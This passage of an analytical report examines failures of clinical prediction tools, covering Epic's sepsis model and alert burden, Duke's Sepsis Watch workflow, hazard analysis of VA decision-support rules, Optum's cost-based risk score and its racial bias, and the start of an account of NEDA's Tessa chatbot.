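| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 is a real improvement on version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7 to 14 percent on the same patients. Michigan's improvement is larger than the change from 12 percent in 2021 to 13 percent suggests, because the older study used a broader definition under which sepsis was more common, and the old model caught only a third of cases. Version 2 also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers discarded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

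Even so, at least 74 percent of the patients flagged at every site did not have sepsis. The reason is mostly arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of patients who develop sepsis, *s* the sensitivity (the share of those patients whom the model flags) and *c* the specificity (the share of the others whom it correctly leaves alone). Then

positive predictive value = *sp* ÷ [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

The first term, *sp*, stands for correct alerts and the second for false ones. When sepsis is rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so a small false-alarm rate applies to nearly every patient in the hospital.

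Among 10,000 patients at MetroHealth, where the model ranked patients best, about 180 develop sepsis. The model flags 60 percent of them, or 108, and wrongly flags 4 percent of the other 9,820, or 393. Of these 501 alerts, 22 percent are correct (20 percent before rounding the inputs). In Oregon the model wrongly flags three times as large a share of patients without sepsis, but a higher proportion of its alerts are correct because sepsis is more than three times as common there. Oregon's staff still have far more alerts to handle, about 1,500 per 10,000 patients. For half of MetroHealth's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4 percent to 1.1 percent.

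The figures also leave out some of the hardest patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 percent.

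### How many times one patient counts

The table counts each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated every score separately and found that staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. They recommend silencing repeat alerts for a fixed period, which substantially reduced the number of alerts in their simulation but did not make the alerts more accurate.

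Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger gap between the two ways of counting. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area, using version 2 of the model without local tuning. There were 6 false alerts for every correct one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by prediction. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. Counting by patient uses the highest score from the whole stay if the patient never develops sepsis, but only from the eight hours before sepsis if the patient does. It therefore ignores earlier false alarms about patients who later develop sepsis.

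Silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think that an early false alarm often silenced a later, useful alert about the same patient. The loss may be smaller in practice, since a nurse who checked the patient after the first alert may continue to monitor them. Still, a hospital can make a model perform worse, or at least alert later, through a setting meant to protect its staff.

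### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to medical records, and different rules give different results. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* applied several to 286,759 encounters and found sepsis rates from 4.4 to 11.3 percent. Of the 21,550 cases that met Sepsis-3, an international definition common in research, only 7,763 also met the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

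Epic told Pew Charitable Trusts that the 2021 study had defined sepsis differently from Epic's model, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. So Epic's and Michigan's figures differ partly because the two disagree about what the model should predict, and a better algorithm would not resolve that disagreement.

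The choice still matters for version 2. Dutta and colleagues ran it without showing anyone the scores, on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group, and measured the same predictions against three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and training models | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports to Medicare | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
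| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three AUROCs, but the highest AUROC does not correspond to the most reliable alerts. At thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4 percent of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, compared with 6.8 percent under SEP-1, a definition that fewer patients meet.

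In its latest reply to critics, Epic told TechTarget that the studies in Patel's review largely concerned first-generation models, and it cited the four-system study as independent validation of the current model (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). This is a fair defence of version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2.

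The label still depends on clinicians' judgement under the new definition, Sepsis-3, because a case counts only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a patient whose sepsis nobody recognises or treats, the alert counts as a false alarm. The official onset can also come later than doctors would want to act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before onset under Sepsis-3. They may have been quicker to suspect sepsis on paper than on a busy ward. At the four health systems that tested version 2, its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians placed their first order.

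## What happens after a sepsis alert

Even a correct alert doesn't help a patient until somebody acts on it. The validation studies of Epic's model mostly don't cover what happens after the alert, which depends on who receives it and what that person is allowed to do.

The best-documented example is Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke University's hospital built for its own emergency department. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe its design and first months of use in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Most of them had built the tool and had an interest in its success. But one co-author, Elish, the anthropologist who wrote *Moral Crumple Zones*, had separate funding. The study also draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation.

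### From the screen to the antibiotics

Duke's earlier alert was a pop-up in the patient's record, based on a simple score. For some high-risk patients it appeared more than 100 times a day. Staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications, and patients' outcomes did not improve. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that nurses dismissed 63.4 percent of alerts from what seems to be the same system.

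For Sepsis Watch, the team sent the alerts to a small group of rapid response nurses instead of everyone who opened a chart. An alert goes through four steps:

1. Every hour, the model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. If the risk is above 60 percent, the patient appears in red on an iPad. A separate check every five minutes marks patients in black if they already meet the criteria for sepsis.
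2. The nurse who monitors the iPad telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. The nurse may not diagnose sepsis or start treatment.
3. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. If not, the nurse moves the patient to a list of people already screened.
4. If so, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and follows the case until staff have completed the recommended treatment.

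Staff have little time to respond to an alert. At Duke, sepsis began an average of two hours after admission, so waiting up to an hour for the next score can take up much of the warning time. At the 60 percent threshold, only 20 percent of the model's alerts were correct, so most calls about red patients concerned someone who did not have sepsis.

The telephone call was a weak point in the first few weeks. Emergency physicians never saw the iPad, and many did not know that the system existed, so the department's medical and nursing directors had to explain it again.

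Duke's clinicians thought that most failures in sepsis care happened when staff did not follow up on a case they had already detected. Medicare's quality measure for sepsis, SEP-1, requires dozens of steps in the six hours after detection. The clinicians' view was a judgement rather than a count of failures, but it shaped the software's design. Most of the software's functions track treatment, and a test of the model alone would not cover them.

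When a physician rejects a sepsis alert, the rejection does not show whether the model or the physician was wrong. Duke learned about mistakes mainly through meetings. A committee met every month to discuss cases of missed diagnosis and failed treatment. Nurses' comments led to workflow changes after one month, and staff feedback led to a new version of the screen after two. The clinical team had also set targets in advance and discussed switching the system off if it missed them.

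### The nurses' work

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' work "repair work". A new system breaks existing habits and relationships, and somebody has to mend them before it can be useful. At Duke, the telephone call upset the usual hierarchy because a nurse was now telling a senior physician which patients might have a deadly condition. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, points out that the nurse had not seen the patient. Some physicians did not consider sepsis a priority in their department and felt that the calls interfered with their judgement.

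Physicians also asked why the model had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The nurses began reading through the patient's chart before calling, so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. The design team had not planned this step. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses also drew on what they knew about the team's schedules.

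The model's accuracy figures don't reflect any of this. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by another health system, Summa Health. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, which is a strong result, but it would have been the same if physicians had ignored every call from a nurse. A hospital that adopts Sepsis Watch because of these figures gets the model without the nurses who call physicians at Duke.

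The fieldwork covers one hospital and cannot measure how much the nurses' work helped patients. Managers at Duke told Elish and Watkins that care had improved dramatically. Royer writes that the two researchers wondered whether the model had caused the improvement, since regular calls about sepsis might have kept physicians thinking about it regardless of which patients the calls concerned. A trial could test this by having nurses make the same calls based on a much simpler score.

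### Whether alerts help patients

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of alerts from Epic's model at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Between August and December 2019, the researchers randomly assigned adults in the emergency department to ordinary care or ordinary care plus an alert. The alert put a flag in the patient's record for the treating staff and notified the department's pharmacist.

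*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a trial at a Thai hospital that randomised patients in groups. It also covers a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The TREWS researchers examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest.

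Two more studies compared patients before and after a sepsis model's launch. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments, where an alert to the nurse prompted staff to gather for a "sepsis huddle". *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) covers inpatients in one health system that began showing clinicians the scores from Epic's model in August 2024. It compares patients' outcomes with what a statistical model trained on earlier patients predicted would have happened without the alerts.

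| Study | Design | Comparison | Antibiotics | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | Randomised | 285 patients with the alert, 313 without | Median 2.3 hours after arrival, against 3.0 | Median 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, against 22.5 |
| Thai hospital | Randomised in groups | 256 patients with the alert, 318 without | 68.4% treated within an hour, against 60.1% | – |
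| TREWS | Observational | Alert confirmed within three hours, or later | – | Mortality 18.7% lower with early confirmation |
| Children's departments | Before and after | 1,114 sepsis cases after launch, 741 before | Mean 102 minutes, against 112 | 30-day mortality 4.7%, against 6.1% (could be chance) |
| Epic's model, 2024 | Before and after | 14,254 hospital stays, against modelled expectations | 43.5% of patients received them, against 47.0% expected | Mortality 1.21%, against 1.82% expected |

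Only the two randomised trials have designs that support a causal claim. At MetroHealth, the alert and the pharmacist's notice together probably caused the earlier treatment, and overall antibiotic use did not increase. The gain in days out of hospital is harder to explain. If each hour's delay raises mortality by 4 percent, treating patients 42 minutes sooner would lower it by only about 3 percent, which seems too little to add 1.6 days to the median time out of hospital. The alert may have improved care in other ways, or chance may have exaggerated the benefit in a trial of 598 patients.

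Because the trial compared the whole package with ordinary care, it can't show whether the flag or the pharmacist mattered more, or whether a simpler score would have done as well in the same workflow.

The TREWS comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of how staff respond to an alert. Every patient in it had sepsis and an alert from the same system, so a difference in the model's accuracy can't explain the difference in deaths. But quick confirmation wasn't randomly assigned. As Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains, an overstretched team might confirm alerts late and also give worse care for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could and still describe the result as an association.

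The 2026 study of Epic's model reports the largest benefit and has one of the weakest designs. Its mortality figures imply about 87 fewer deaths than expected among the 14,254 stays. If 5 percent of those patients had sepsis, an assumption based on rates elsewhere, the alerts would have had to save about one in eight of the patients with sepsis, which is a very large effect for an early warning. The periods also differ in ways unrelated to the alerts. The earlier one included a whole winter, while the later one ended on 26 December. The number of stays in the data fell from about 195 a day to 111, so the mix of patients may also have changed. The statistical model can correct for such differences only if the records capture them.

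Before-and-after comparisons can make a sepsis alert look more effective than it is. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) covers 607,980 patients with infections that can lead to sepsis, at three English hospital trusts. Mortality was lower at all three after they introduced a screening tool. After the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, admission patterns and existing trends, only one trust had a significant fall linked to its digital alert. These alerts used simple rules instead of machine learning, but the same problem affects any study that compares two periods.

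### Accuracy or workflow

A focus on workflow can draw attention away from a bad model. Epic's first version seems to have disappointed largely because it ranked patients poorly, and changing how nurses and pharmacists responded probably could not have made up for that. At Michigan, even a perfect response to every alert could have helped only the 183 flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics, 7 percent of those with sepsis.

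How many of those 183 patients benefit still depends on how staff respond to the alerts. If staff had cancelled 86 percent of the alerts, as they did with Duke's old pop-up, and had cancelled useful and useless ones equally often, alerts for about 26 of the patients would have remained. A model that found twice as many untreated patients would then have helped about 52, but a better response to the original model could have helped far more.

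The two factors also affect each other through alert fatigue, so some of what looks like a workflow failure begins with poor accuracy.

The outcome studies suggest that the effect of sepsis alerts on treatment depends on more than the model's accuracy. The model in the Thai trial had an AUROC of 0.93, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, probably because the hospital was already fast. At the children's departments, the model performed worse than its vendor had reported, yet patients received intravenous fluids 17 minutes sooner after the launch. Version 1 of Epic's model, which performed badly at Michigan, sped up treatment at MetroHealth in 2019. In a statement from Case Western Reserve University, the MetroHealth trial's lead author objected that other researchers had tested the score "in isolation". However, when four health systems later tested version 2,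 its AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, so the model may simply suit MetroHealth's patients better.

Hospitals can also improve sepsis care without a machine-learning model. *The impact of a sepsis performance improvement program in the emergency department* describes an Amsterdam hospital that introduced a dedicated sepsis team, daily audits and weekly feedback alongside a simple screening tool. Nearly all its measures of the care process improved, but the study included only 265 patients, and the pandemic fell between the two periods it compared. By contrast, *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) found that a new screening score at a Bangkok hospital did not get antibiotics to patients any sooner.

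Honeyford and colleagues also interviewed and observed hospital staff to learn what made alerts effective. Alerts worked better on general wards than in intensive care. They also worked better where an emergency outreach team was available around the clock and where they did not compete with other alert systems.

The evidence suggests that poor accuracy explains much of the result at Michigan, but that accuracy alone does not predict whether an alert will help. Properly separating the effects of accuracy and workflow would take a trial that gave the same model's alerts to wards using different workflows, and none of these studies ran one.

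### Searching for hazards with STPA

Analysts can also examine the workflow with STPA, a method for finding hazards in advance rather than explaining a particular accident. For Duke's telephone call, they would ask what happens if the nurse does not call, calls about the wrong patient or calls an hour late, and what could cause each.

*A system safety approach to assessing risks in the sepsis treatment process* (Kaya, 2020) applied STPA to sepsis care and compared the results with an earlier FRAM study. STPA identified more risks and produced more safety recommendations, while FRAM gave a deeper understanding of how the process worked. A longer list of risks is useful for prevention, but it does not show which risks actually harm patients.

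A hazard analysis can also change the model itself. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied an AI system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They mapped the clinical workflow and looked for hazards in it. One major hazard was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, so they redesigned the model to prevent it. They also had the doctor choose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, which would let a later trial measure how much the recommendation influenced the doctor. Their evidence comes from tests of the model, not from its use on patients.

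The most detailed analysis, *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025), applies STPA to decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. Decision support here means the software rules that produce alerts, reminders and other advice for clinicians. The analysis covers much more than sepsis, and the rules are not necessarily AI models.

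One unsafe action in Kim (2025), *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, is failing to update an alert rule. The rule reminds clinicians to order a laboratory test for patients who take a certain drug. If the record system changes its internal code for the drug and the technical staff do not update the rule, the reminder may stop appearing even though the software is working as written. According to Kim, the staff may believe that another group has already made the change, be under orders to freeze all updates, or take the absence of alerts as a sign that the rule is working.

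That last mistake is possible because the VA has little feedback about its rules. Thomas and colleagues found that nobody actively monitored the available data on whether rules were useful. The technical team learned of broken rules mainly when someone reported one, so it is unlikely to find out about a useless alert if the clinician dismisses it and says nothing. The team also said it received no findings from the VA's investigations of harm to patients, even when a rule had contributed. The reasons for creating a rule were on record, but no formal system linked them to the rule once it was in use.

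Thomas and colleagues recommend that every rule have an owner who keeps it up to date, checks whether it helps and looks for unintended effects. They also want the VA to hire enough staff to monitor rules before anyone complains, and to share what it learns from its investigations. Kim adds that clinicians should be warned not to rely on a rule that nobody has updated.

These proposals follow sensibly from the gaps, but the analysis does not show how often the gaps harm patients or how much the fixes would help. Leveson, who developed STPA, also co-wrote the report. Duke's experience gives some practical support to the idea of an owner. The team that built Sepsis Watch remained responsible for it after launch and kept a monitor in its office showing what the model was doing. At the VA, three or four people were managing thousands of rules.

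## The healthcare risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer extra help with conditions such as diabetes and heart failure to patients whose health is likely to get worse over the coming year. Places are limited, so health systems use software that gives patients a risk score to help decide who gets one. One of the most widely used scores comes from Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which belongs to the insurance group UnitedHealth.

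Optum's model predicts how much each patient's care will cost, but its users cared about how ill each patient was. Future spending is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of what its users care about. Epic trained its first sepsis model on another proxy label, billing codes.

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Their study is an audit, so it is good evidence of what the score did but reveals little about what people at Optum or its customers were thinking.

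### From unequal care to fewer places

Black patients in the United States tend to receive less care than white patients who are equally ill, so hospitals and insurers spend less on them. A model that predicts spending accurately therefore gives them lower scores, and fewer of them reach the threshold for the programme.

The audit's data covered every step except why care was unequal, so the researchers drew on earlier work to explain it. Morse summarises their two explanations in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Poverty makes it harder to see a doctor because of transport, jobs or child care, and this can affect even people with insurance, which everyone in the study had. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or the relationship between doctor and patient. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those with a Black doctor took up more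 of the recommended preventive care.

The patients in the audit came from one academic medical centre. A score at or above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Between the 55th and 96th percentiles, enrolment depended on the patient's doctor. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Yet patients with equal scores later had similar costs regardless of race, so comparing scores with spending would not have revealed a problem.

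Of the patients the score identified automatically, 17.7 percent were Black. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5 percent without the bias. Both figures cover only automatic identification, although Morse describes them as shares of the patients who receive extra help. Doctors helped decide many other cases.

Counting Black patients in the programme would not have revealed the problem either. In a synthetic version of the data that the researchers released, 11 percent of the records are for Black patients. If the original data were similar, Black patients made up a larger share of the automatic group than of all patients, but a smaller share than their level of illness warranted.

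The audit also does not establish how much the lost places damaged anyone's health. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a later article from the same research group, calls the harm "unmeasured".

### Two patients with the same illness

An example with invented figures shows how a model can predict its label perfectly and still misallocate care. Suppose that a patient with good access to care costs $2,500 a year for each chronic condition, and a patient with poor access costs $2,000. Two patients have four conditions each. The model predicts their costs exactly, at $10,000 and $8,000. If the programme takes everyone at $10,000 or above, it takes the first patient and leaves out the second. To qualify, the patient with poor access needs

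10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 conditions,

while the other needs only 10,000 ÷ 2,500 = 4. The patient with poor access therefore has to be 25 percent sicker to get the same score, close to the 26 percent gap in the audit.

A more accurate cost model cannot help here, because the error is already zero. A less accurate one might be fairer, because without information about access it might predict $9,000 for both patients and so treat them alike. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reports a similar result from the audit's data, comparing simple and complex models of future cost by how well they identify patients with at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that when developers have only a proxy label, leaving out some predictors can make a score both more accurate and fairer.

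Leaving race out of a model's inputs is not enough to keep its predictions from differing by race. Optum's model used neither race nor income, but it still predicted the difference in costs between Black and white patients.

### Models trained on other labels

The researchers tested the label directly by training models to predict different quantities while keeping the rest of the process the same. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, give the results:

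| What the model predicted | Black share of the high-priority group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14% |
| Avoidable cost | 21% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 27% |

Since only the label changed, this is the best evidence that the label caused much of the disparity. It also gives a lower estimate of what a new label can achieve. A model trained to predict illness reached 27 percent, whereas the 46.5 percent was calculated for a hypothetical score without bias.

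The count of chronic conditions is itself an imperfect label. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so it probably misses some illness among people with poor access to care. The researchers therefore also compared the scores with laboratory results and blood pressure, though patients who never see a doctor have no test results either. Black patients were sicker on most of these measures at most levels of the score.

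Illness also doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from the programme. A very ill patient may already have all the help that a care manager could arrange. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out a framework for proxy labels, calls the wider problem "omitted payoffs bias", meaning that decision-makers often care about things that the label leaves out.

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar bias in models trained to predict high spending from a national survey, so the problem is not limited to one hospital or company. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, badly chosen labels cause bias far more often than unrepresentative training data does. They base this on their work with dozens of organisations, which may not be typical. One of their examples is emergency triage, where nurses estimate how many resources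 a patient will use, although the aim is to identify who needs attention first.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the synthetic data, which contain 48,784 patient-years. They converted Optum's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36 observed. But the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and too many for the healthier groups.

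The score underestimated illness in that sicker third, which included about 49 percent of the records for Black patients and 33 percent of those for white patients. Within that third, it also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'.

Modenesi and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in the label, which was illness for one and cost for the other. The illness model showed no detectable racial gap within any group of similar patients, though a small gap remained overall. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed. The records were synthetic, so these results may not hold exactly for the original patients.

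### Why developers chose cost and hospitals kept it

The simplest explanation for predicting cost is that it was in the data. In his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) pointed out that health datasets contain no variable called "future health needs". They do contain spending, and sick people generally cost more, so the researchers considered the choice reasonable on its face. This explains why developers might start with cost, but the health system's records also held the diagnoses and test results that the researchers used in the audit, so a label closer to illness was available.

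The buyers' aims probably mattered too. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who predict cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to reduce spending itself. Hospitals had a reason to want to reduce spending. According to the researchers, as reported in Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, insurers used contracts to pass some of the financial risk of patients' care to hospitals. For a hospital with such a contract, cost was arguably part of what the score was meant to predict.

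Even so, total cost is an odd thing to predict if the goal is to save money. A care manager can prevent an emergency admission but not an unavoidable operation, so a hospital that wanted to save money should have cared more about avoidable cost. In the label experiment, predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost raised the Black share of the priority group from 14 to 21 percent.

Users of the score had little feedback that could have corrected it. Spending data confirmed that the score predicted cost well, but no routine check compared the scores with illness by race. Patients who were not offered extra help had no obvious way to know that a score was the reason. According to Brookings, the makers, buyers, regulators and people affected all failed to notice the bias.

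Obermeyer and colleagues describe one organisation that tried to collect the missing feedback. It wanted to help people with uncontrolled diabetes, but many had never had the relevant blood test. It trained a model on patients who had taken the test, used it to predict results for the rest, and planned to send home-testing kits to those at highest predicted risk. In early results, the people identified were disproportionately patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

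Explanations of what individuals failed to understand are much more speculative. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a cost label, that compliance teams may not have known how to audit it, and that clinicians may not have known what a low score could mean. *No computation without representation* (2020) suggests that a more diverse team might have spotted the problem. Both explanations are plausible but inferred from the outcome. A CAST analysis would require asking designers, sales staff and hospital managers what they thought the score measured.

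There is some evidence of confusion about what the score measured. Obermeyer told the Senate that many developers describe a prediction of cost as a prediction of "health risks" or "health needs". If Optum's customers read the score that way, they misunderstood it, and accurate cost predictions would not have corrected the mistake.

### Optum's reply and the joint repair

When the researchers reported their results to Optum, the company repeated the analysis on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and found the same bias. The bias is therefore unlikely to be specific to the one medical centre that the audit covered.

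Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It said the study had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, and UnitedHealth added that this was "what it was designed to do". That is accurate, and the researchers had never disputed it. Optum also said that customers should combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

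This second argument is stronger, because it concerns how the health system used the score. But patients at the 97th percentile were identified automatically, and doctors' judgement could not fully make up for a low score if it kept a patient from being considered at all. The failure seems to lie partly in how the score passed from vendor to deployer, since Optum supplied a forecast of cost and its customer used it to rank people by need.

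The researchers and Optum then worked together to fix the score, and Obermeyer took no salary for it, according to a *Nature* news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. Their new version combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. It reduced bias by 84 percent according to the *Nature* report and Government Technology, or by 86 percent according to Chicago Booth.

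The repair had been tested on data, but that did not settle what hospitals would use. Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, though he did not name them. He has a professional interest in the matter because he co-founded a company that offers a free service for evaluating medical algorithms. If he is right, testing a repair was not enough to get it adopted.

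### A wrong objective is also a fault in the model

This case fits poorly with the view that failures lie outside the model. Alignment researchers have long warned about training a model towards the wrong objective, and *No computation without representation* describes the Optum score as having a "mis-specified objective function". The researchers who found the bias did so by comparing the model's outputs with patients' health, without having to reconstruct any organisation's decisions. Changing the label removed much of the disparity.

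The objection is right about the cause of the disparity and its repair, and later work strengthens it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing a less biased label from several options, using a sample of only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data.

But a narrower study of the model would have missed the fault. Modenesi and colleagues point out that an audit against the recorded outcome cannot detect bias in the outcome itself. An engineer who tested Optum's model against future spending would have found that it worked equally well for Black and white patients. To find the fault, the engineer had to know that hospitals were using the score to choose people for extra care, and then test it against a measure of illness. The method that needs only 1,024 patients also works only if someone has included illness among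 the possible labels.

A model-centred analysis can include that step if the analyst asks what decision the score supports. But it would not explain why so many organisations accepted the label, or why biased scores apparently stayed in use for years after the audit.

### US rules on biased health algorithms

Within weeks of the audit, on 25 October 2019, the heads of New York's Department of Financial Services and its health department called on UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In July 2024 the financial regulator told insurers to assess outside data and AI systems for unfair discrimination before using them, and to look for a less biased alternative if one group fared worse. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes this as guidance on underwriting and pricing, which are different decisions from choosing patients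 for extra care.

In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare gave broader advice to Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurers that cover many older Americans. It told them to make sure, before using an algorithm, that it would not introduce or worsen bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. A plan that tested a risk score only against cost could follow this advice and still miss a bias like Optum's.

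At a Senate hearing that February, Wyden (2024) named Optum's tool in a statement on AI that perpetuates racial bias. Obermeyer proposed that public programmes pay for an algorithm only if its developer stated exactly what it predicted and it proved accurate on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. The first condition would at least stop a vendor from selling a cost forecast as a measure of need.

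In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised a rule that eases the certification of health software. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the rule stopped well short of the overhaul proposed in December 2025.

Another 2026 rule bears more directly on this case. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that HHS will no longer use disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group, even if it treats everyone by the same rule. Optum's score closely fits that description because it did not use race, and the researchers thought the bias could have arisen from reasonable choices. A Title VI complaint to HHS about a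 similar score would now probably need evidence of intentional discrimination, which an audit of scores and health records is poorly suited to provide.

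## Chatbots that failed after updates and handoffs

Optum's customers may have misunderstood its risk score from the start, but a deployer's correct understanding of a product can also become wrong when the vendor changes the software. This apparently happened to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. In May 2023 its chatbot, Tessa, gave dieting advice to people who had come to NEDA's website about eating disorders.

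Nobody has published an independent investigation of Tessa. The researchers who built the chatbot described its design and early faults in detail, but nearly everything known about its 2023 failure comes from news reports quoting those involved. The evidence on two other chatbots in this section comes from a Canadian tribunal's ruling on a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot and from two accounts OpenAI published of a ChatGPT update it had to withdraw.

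### Tessa's script and its trial

Tessa was meant to make an existing prevention course cheaper. The course, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, worked better when a trained human moderator guided the participants, but this took more than 45 minutes of the moderator's time, according to MDedge. A team from several universities, with funding from NEDA, therefore moved the course onto a chatbot platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

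*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa, a chatbot that led women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and critical comments. The researchers wrote Tessa's replies in advance. Some parts came from X2AI's wider platform, including a crisis module and an algorithm that classified users' messages as positive or negative, so the paper calls Tessa a hybrid.

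Prewritten replies could also do harm. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the reply congratulated her on her hard work. The researchers changed the reply to thank users for thinking about the question, which removed the praise but still did not address what the user had written.

Chan and colleagues found such exchanges by reading transcripts. Between December 2019 and May 2020, they went through more than 150,000 messages in at most 60 hours. They also discovered that a reminder they had added across the whole system had stopped some users from unsubscribing. They recommended that reviewers keep reading transcripts even after a chatbot is finished, because any change can cause new problems.

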